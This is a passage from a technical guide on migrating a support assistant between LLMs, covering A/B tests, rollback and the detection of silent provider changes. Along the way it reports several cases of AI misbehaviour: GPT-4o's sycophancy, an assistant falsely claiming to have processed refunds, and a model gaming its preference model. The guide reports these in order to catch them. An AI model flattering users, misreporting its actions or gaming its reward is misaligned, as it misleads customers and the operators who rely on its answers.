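| Staff edits to drafted replies | The draft was wrong or unclear | A busy agent sends a poor draft unchanged, or rewrites a correct one to taste |
| Task completion | The refund or booking went through | A refund to the wrong customer also goes through |
| Complaints and ratings | Customers noticed a problem | Few customers respond, and mostly about severe problems |
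| Cost per answer | The model is cheap to run | A cheap answer that leads to a second question may cost more in total |

A rise in escalations can be misleading. Under the adapted prompt, the candidate should offer a human agent when the policy pages don't settle a question. If it does this more consistently than the incumbent did, escalations will rise because the assistant is guessing less. The company would have to read a sample of the extra escalations to check whether this is the cause.

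Fin's main measure is the resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the customer confirms that the assistant resolved the issue or no human was needed afterwards. Fin values confirmed resolutions much more, since a silent customer may simply have left. It also warns that a team can raise the rate by making a human harder to reach. Fin has held back changes that clearly raised the resolution rate because its judges found other faults, such as worse handovers to staff.

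A signal from users' behaviour can also stay nearly the same while quality falls. *SAGE* (2026) reports an incident at a job-search service in which a measure of poor search results rose 40% in a week, while the closest behavioural signal, the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications, barely changed.

False answers that please customers are the hardest to catch, because they improve most of the signals at once. In 2024 Fin gave its assistant the full conversation instead of a summary, and the assistant began telling customers that it had processed refunds when it had no way to. Fin's judge for unsupported statements flagged the problem, and Fin needed about two months to produce a version that was better on both counts. A customer who believes that her refund is on its way has no reason to complain or ask for a human that day. The customer with the opened headphones might give a thumbs-up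 to an assistant that wrongly promised to accept them after 20 days, and complain only when the warehouse sends them back.

For that reason, the support company should follow both groups for a few weeks after the test and count late complaints and disputed returns. Reviewers should also read a random sample of conversations from each group without knowing which model was used.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

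OpenAI learned how misleading users' approval can be when it updated GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describe the episode. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

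Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked generally good, and a small A/B test suggested users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had no score to support this because OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Other testers were more concerned with changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

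The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. According to its second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

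The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had used in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI published no figures from the test, so outsiders can't tell whether a longer or larger test would have revealed the problem.

OpenAI then said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the A/B results were good. It added sycophancy tests, gave more weight to hands-on testers, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

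Most companies don't train their models, but they can make the same mistake with prompts. If the support company kept every prompt wording that raised its thumbs-up rate, it would select for agreeable answers, and the higher rate would not show that the answers had improved.

### When offline and live results agree

Offline and live results agreed closely when Fin replaced one of its models. Fin had used GPT-4.1 to summarise each customer's problem before searching for an answer, and trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 14B, to take over that step. Offline, the assistant could answer 63.4% of questions with the new model and 63.3% with the old. In a week-long A/B test, the live rate fell by 0.1 points, customer satisfaction didn't change, and cost fell by 12.5%. Close agreement was easier to achieve here because the model did one narrow job and customers never read its output.

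Meta's results with chatbots that play characters were less consistent. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes testing each new version for seven days with about 10% of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased both the number of people using the chatbots and how much they used them. The exception, version 12, had the best offline score. A model trained to predict people's preferences rated its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, compared with 50% to 65% for the successful versions. In the live test, the number of people using the chatbots was flat and the amount of use fell 2.9%.

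Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the preference model. An earlier warning was that a second preference model, applied to conversations from inside the company, chose version 12 only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a danger sign. The support company could likewise be suspicious if a week of prompt revisions produces an unusually large gain in its judge's scores but no gain in those of a judge from another model family.

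Li, Nath and colleagues show more directly why the effect of changing the model is harder to predict than the effect of changing the prompt. Their offline score estimated how likely a user was to return within six hours. They compared it with 113 live results from eight experiments, and separated pairs of models in the same capability tier from pairs in different tiers.

| | Same tier (78 pairs) | Different tiers (35 pairs) |
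|---|---|---|
| Offline score predicted a difference | 40 | 32 |
| Live test confirmed it | 23 | 1 |
| Live test showed the opposite | 0 | 31 |

The score was moderately useful for comparing similar models and almost always backwards when one model was more capable than the other. A corrected version, which used past experiments and accounted for the tiers, made no predictions in the wrong direction. A company that makes a few switches a year lacks the past experiments this correction needs. These experiments also measured how much people used the assistant, which is a doubtful goal for customer support because a person who comes back within six hours may have received a wrong answer.

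### Keeping a way back

GitLab puts each new model behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on for chosen users without a new software release. If problems appear, staff switch the flag off to return to the old model. The support company's flag should change the model name, prompt, settings and tool descriptions together. If switching it off restored only the model name, the old model would run with the adapted prompt, which lacks the lines in capitals that it needed, and would do worse than before the switch.

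Switching back to the incumbent also affects customers in the middle of a conversation. The incumbent may not accept the candidate's stored reasoning or tool calls, so the company should either let those conversations finish on the candidate or pass only the visible messages to the incumbent. Passing the messages is safer if the candidate is causing harm. Switching back doesn't reverse refunds the candidate has already issued, so the logs have to record which model took each action.

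GitLab removes the flag once the new model is stable. The support company should keep its flag at least until it stops counting late complaints, and run a few stored questions through the old setup each week to confirm that it still works.

Once the provider retires the old model, using the flag to switch back produces errors. A company that left Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 29, 2026 would have one day to switch back. With 60 days' notice, the support company could finish offline tests and prompt changes by day 30, run the limited release and the A/B test by day 42, and then move everyone to the new model. That would leave 18 days to find problems and return to the old model.

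After that date, the company needs another fallback. Sometimes a different cloud service still hosts the old model. Otherwise the best substitute is the runner-up from the offline tests, with a prompt adapted to it, if it has recently passed the full test suite. The company can also change the instructions first, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night, or send the affected types of question to human agents while it repairs the prompt.

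## Detecting unannounced changes after the switch

After the support company switches models, its team may not run the test suite again until the next candidate appears. The answers can still change in the meantime, because the provider can alter the service without changing the model's name.

### What can change behind a fixed name

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the parts of a hosted model service: the weights, system prompts, document search, tools, misuse classifiers, safety filters, text generation settings, serving software, hardware and request routing. The host can also reduce the model's precision by storing each weight with fewer digits, known as quantisation, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly different.

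There are public examples of several of these parts changing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, began sending requests for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B. The company recorded this in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could have used the new model without knowing. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 also kept the model's old name.

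System prompts are easier to change than weights. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to keep final responses to 100 words or less. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20 (InfoQ, 2026). The change did not affect companies that send their own prompts to the model, but some hosts add a system prompt to their customers' requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, examined 37 services that hosted one of two open-weight models. Ten of them ran the model at very low precision, documented adding their own system prompt, or ignored the customer's temperature setting.

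A dated snapshot is meant to keep the same weights, but that doesn't guarantee that the rest of the system serving the model stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that customers also cannot check which configuration produced a response.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because these were separate dated snapshots, the study shows how an application's behavior could change if it used an alias and the provider moved that alias to the newer version, but not that a snapshot itself changed.

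GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1% in the June version. That version had stopped writing out its steps, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called almost every number composite. Half of the 1,000 numbers were composite, so calling nearly all of them composite gives about 50% accuracy.

The programming result was easier to misread. On 50 easy exercises, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version wrapped its code in code-block marks, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March ones, so the code itself had improved. A team whose software runs each answer unaltered would still have had a broken product, but could have fixed it with a few lines of its own code.

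A change in formatting could also make a model look better. GPT-4's share of correct answers in a question-answering agent rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the agent's software could not read the March version's replies.

Chen and colleagues also ran an A/A test on one task, an opinion survey, by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The March and June versions differed from each other on 27% of answers, much more than chance would explain.

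### Anthropic's faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made answers worse in August and September 2025, although neither the model names nor the weights changed.

The first fault began on August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic made it worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message.

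The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third, a bug in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips, sometimes dropped the most likely token from consideration, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic started investigating late that month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

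The support company's test suite would probably have missed the first three weeks too. If 0.8% of its requests had gone to the wrong servers, about 26 of its 3,300 daily questions would have been affected. Even if all those answers had been wrong, an 85% pass rate would have fallen by only 0.7 points. With 16% of requests misrouted, the fall could have reached 13.6 points, which the suite would have caught easily.

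### What fingerprints show

Some OpenAI responses include a *system fingerprint*, a short code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent the same prompt to six model names from one account, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices).

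| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, snapshot of May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, snapshot of April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, alias | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 fingerprints each, so a fingerprint can't serve as a fixed identifier. The study didn't compare the answers that came with different fingerprints, so it doesn't show that any snapshot behaved differently. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint depends on, and a new server or a software update might change it without affecting any answers.

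New fingerprints appear too often for a team to investigate each one, but they might still help detect when an alias has moved to a different snapshot. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. But OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer interface, so this check is of little use to a new application.

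### Four ways to detect a change

The most direct method is to rerun a small set of test items and compare the scores. It measures what the company cares about, but it needs many answers to detect a small change. If, as before, 7% of items change their result when the same model answers them again, chance alone gives the difference between two single runs of 100 items a standard error of 2.6 points. The team would then reliably detect only falls of about 7 points or more. Frequent runs also cost money. DailyBench, an outside project, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the runs cost $5 a day.

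*Model equality testing* compares the answers themselves without scoring them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each. These are the reference answers.
2. Later, collect ten new answers to each prompt at the same settings.
3. Measure how alike two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
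4. Calculate the distance between the two sets:

distance = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

5. Shuffle the old and new answers together many times, recalculate the distance each time, and see how often chance produces one as large.

The test measures the distance between old and new answers. If nothing has changed, a new answer resembles an old one as much as two old ones resemble each other, and the distance is close to zero. In simulations with quantised models and models watermarked with a hidden pattern in their choice of words, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

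*Log-probability tracking* uses the probabilities a model gives to the most likely first tokens, which some providers return as logarithms. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the monitoring program repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token. It averages the log-probabilities for each token, then measures how far the averages have moved since the previous period. Averaging is necessary because the values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, for example with the other requests a server is handling at the same time. The method is very cheap, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

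The fourth method needs only the model's output text. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so a small change in the model rarely changes the first word of an answer. The exception is a *border input*, a prompt for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Rounding differences between requests decide which token is picked, so the same prompt sometimes gets one and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the first token is then always the same. Chauvin and colleagues call their version of this method B3IT, for Black-Box Border Input Tracking.

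### A border-input check, worked through

To find border inputs, the team sends many single-token prompts, each three times at the lowest temperature, and keeps five that get more than one answer. For most services this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The team then sends each of the five another 50 times and stores the replies. From then on, it sends each one three times a day and compares the first words of the new replies with those of the stored ones.

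The comparison uses the *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change for the new mix to match the old one. If a prompt used to return each of two words half the time and today returns one of them twice and the other once, the distance is 0.167. If it returns one of them all three times, the distance is 0.5. If it returns only new words, the distance is 1.

| Border input | Stored answers | Monday | Distance | Tuesday | Distance |
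|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 "Hello", 25 "Hi" | Hello, Hi, Hello | 0.167 | Hi, Hi, Hi | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25 "It", 25 "This" | This, This, It | 0.167 | It, It, It | 0.5 |
| 3 | 25 "I", 25 "Sure" | I, I, I | 0.5 | I, I, I | 0.5 |
| 4 | 25 "The", 25 "A" | A, The, The | 0.167 | The, The, The | 0.5 |
| 5 | 25 "Yes", 25 "What" | What, Yes, What | 0.167 | Could, Could, Could | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.233 | | 0.6 |

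Monday looks normal. Input 3 got the same word three times, but an input with two equally likely answers does that by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). An alarm for any single unanimous input would go off on 76% of ordinary days. All five are unanimous by chance only once in 1,024 checks, or about once every three years if the check runs daily, so Tuesday's result is very unlikely to be luck. The new word on input 5 is further evidence of a change.

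That rule would miss a change that breaks only four of the five ties, unless the fifth input happened to be unanimous too. The team could instead raise an alarm when at least four inputs are unanimous, which happens by chance on 1.6% of days, or about six times a year. Requiring this on two days in a row makes false alarms very rare but delays the discovery of a lasting change by a day. Real border inputs are seldom split exactly evenly. One that gives the same word 90% of the time will be unanimous on 73% of days even if the model hasn't changed, so the team should keep the most balanced ones.

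### How well the cheap methods work

Both of Chauvin's teams tested their methods on small open-weight models that they had altered slightly by training them a little further, removing some weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

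| Method | What the provider must return | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 for $332 | – |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 for $146 | 0.61 for $2.20, 0.88 for $67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.92 for $0.14 | Slightly better than border inputs |
| Border inputs | Text | – | 0.90 for $2.20 |

The two tests used different sets of models and alterations, and the 2026 test ran model equality testing at temperature zero, so scores are comparable only within a column. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. Only a provider can run the same experiment on a large commercial model, because it requires altering the weights.

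On live services, Chauvin and colleagues could only look for unexplained jumps. They searched 93 services for border inputs, found at least one at 53 of them, and checked those 53 daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight services showed such a change, including Together AI, which had moved to Ministral on a date that matched its changelog.

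Most of the 53 services hosted inexpensive open-weight models, but they also included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as offered by their developers. Changes were about three times as frequent as in the 2025 study, which tracked log probabilities at 189 services for several months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models. The study found none at OpenAI's 19 services, which included the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o that returned 129 fingerprints in 2026. Because the periods differ, this doesn't prove that those fingerprints were harmless, but it doesn't support the idea that OpenAI's snapshots change often.

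Border inputs are harder to use with models that reason before they answer. The first visible word comes after a long stretch of reasoning, which the customer pays for on every check. Some services let the customer turn reasoning off or read it. For two OpenAI open-weight models on Amazon's service, the reasoning was hidden, so the researchers had no first token to compare.

The method also depends on the temperature setting, which some providers are withdrawing. Without that setting, a model's first word varies on many prompts because the software picks tokens at random, so an even split no longer indicates a near-tie. A support company on a current Claude model would probably have to use model equality testing on short stored questions, perhaps once a week. Each of the 2024 checks cost less than a dollar, although reasoning tokens would add to that.

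### A detected change may do no harm

These methods can detect a single step of further training, a change far too small for customers to notice. An alarm therefore shows only that something has changed. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on programming problems. Some pairs wrote very different text but performed equally well or equally badly.

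A cheap probe can also miss serious harm. It will usually miss a fault that affects a few requests in a hundred. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is an 11% chance that at least one of 15 daily requests does, and one odd answer would not raise the alarm. A probe that checks only the first word of each answer would also not detect a change that made answers shorter but kept the same first word.

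Log probabilities and border inputs can't show whether a change came from a new model or a new graphics chip, and the providers may not help. When the 2025 team asked four providers about suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

Differences in serving software can also cause model equality testing to detect a difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of one model, even at a reputable host. Such a difference is a real change worth investigating if the company is comparing a service's current answers with its past ones, but it is a false alarm if the company is checking whether a host serves the model it advertises.

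### A routine for the support company

The company can check for changes with a cheap probe and, when it detects one, run the more expensive test suite to measure any harm.

| Step | When | What the company runs | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every day | The probe, plus counts of errors, refusals, slow replies and escalations | Whether something may have changed |
| 2 | When the probe fires two days in a row, or a count jumps | The 400 stored items, once | Whether there is a large loss, and where |
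| 3 | When step 2 shows a loss, or leaves doubt | The same items four more times | Whether a smaller loss is real |
| 4 | When the loss is real | A report to the provider, and the fallback if needed | |

The company needs a baseline to detect changes against. In the week after the switch, it should run the newly adopted model on the suite five times and save every answer. It should also run the probe for a couple of weeks before setting any alarm, to learn how much its results vary on ordinary days and at busy hours.

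Repeated runs help more here than in a comparison of two releases, because the company is comparing a model with itself. With 7% of items changing between runs, a single run then and a single run now can reliably detect a loss of about 3.7 points on 400 items. Five runs on each side lower that to about 1.7 points:

2.80 × √(0.07 ÷ (5 × 400)) = 0.017

The company should average and pair the results by item, as in any paired test. If the scores have dropped, it should also have the judge rescore the stored answers, in case the judge has changed.

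If live signals worsen while the suite's scores hold steady, the cause more likely lies with the company's own software or its customers. For example, someone may have rewritten a policy page, or a product recall may have brought in new questions. The suite's context is frozen, so its scores wouldn't reflect either change. A partial fault at the provider could produce the same pattern, so someone should still read a sample of the bad answers.

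Running the suite only after the probe detects a change also limits false alarms. A team that tested its scores every day at the usual 5% threshold would see about 18 significant changes a year even if nothing was wrong. Under the two-day rule, the team would rarely need to run the suite, and the suite and the repeated runs would then both have to show a loss. If they show none, the company records the date, collects new reference answers, and looks for new border inputs, since the old ones have stopped working.

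A useful report to the provider contains the model name, the request times and IDs, and the old and new answers to the same prompt. Anthropic says that reports of specific changes and examples of unexpected behaviour helped it isolate its faults. The repair may still be slow, since the first of those faults lasted about a month.

In the meantime, the company can use the fallback it kept from the switch or try the same model on another cloud service. At the peak, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted on Anthropic's own service, compared with 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults did not affect Amazon's or Google's service. A second host will have its own faults at other times, and the company would need to run the suite there before relying on it.

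### Holding a version fixed

A company that can't accept unannounced changes can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. It can record a checksum of the weights file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. It also has to keep the serving software, the numerical precision, the settings and the template that turns a conversation into the model's input the same. The model and its setup will then change only when the company changes them. Two runs will still differ slightly, because the result of a calculation can depend on which other requests the machine is handling at the same time.

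Paying a host to run an open-weight model doesn't give the same protection, as the 34 suspected changes show. A company with its own copy of the weights can at least check the host against it. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that compares the host's one answer per prompt with about 100 from the local copy. If both come from the same model, the ranks of the host's answers among the local ones should be spread evenly.

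Unannounced changes are harder to detect because honest hosts also choose different settings. *API-TAIL* calibrated the rank-based test and model equality testing to tolerate ordinary differences in temperature, penalties for repeated words and default prompts. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a host that answered 10% of them with a cheaper model. The paper's own method adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the individual answers that remain improbable under the advertised model. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings, but in one setting it never did, even with 400 requests.

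As with a self-hosted judge, the machine would sit idle most of the time, since 100,000 questions a month is little more than two a minute. The company could also use only models with public weights, and its engineers would have to keep the service running at night. Self-hosting suits a company that must be able to reproduce an old answer years later for a regulator or a court. The support company can probably accept a hosted snapshot and spend a few dollars a year on the probe.
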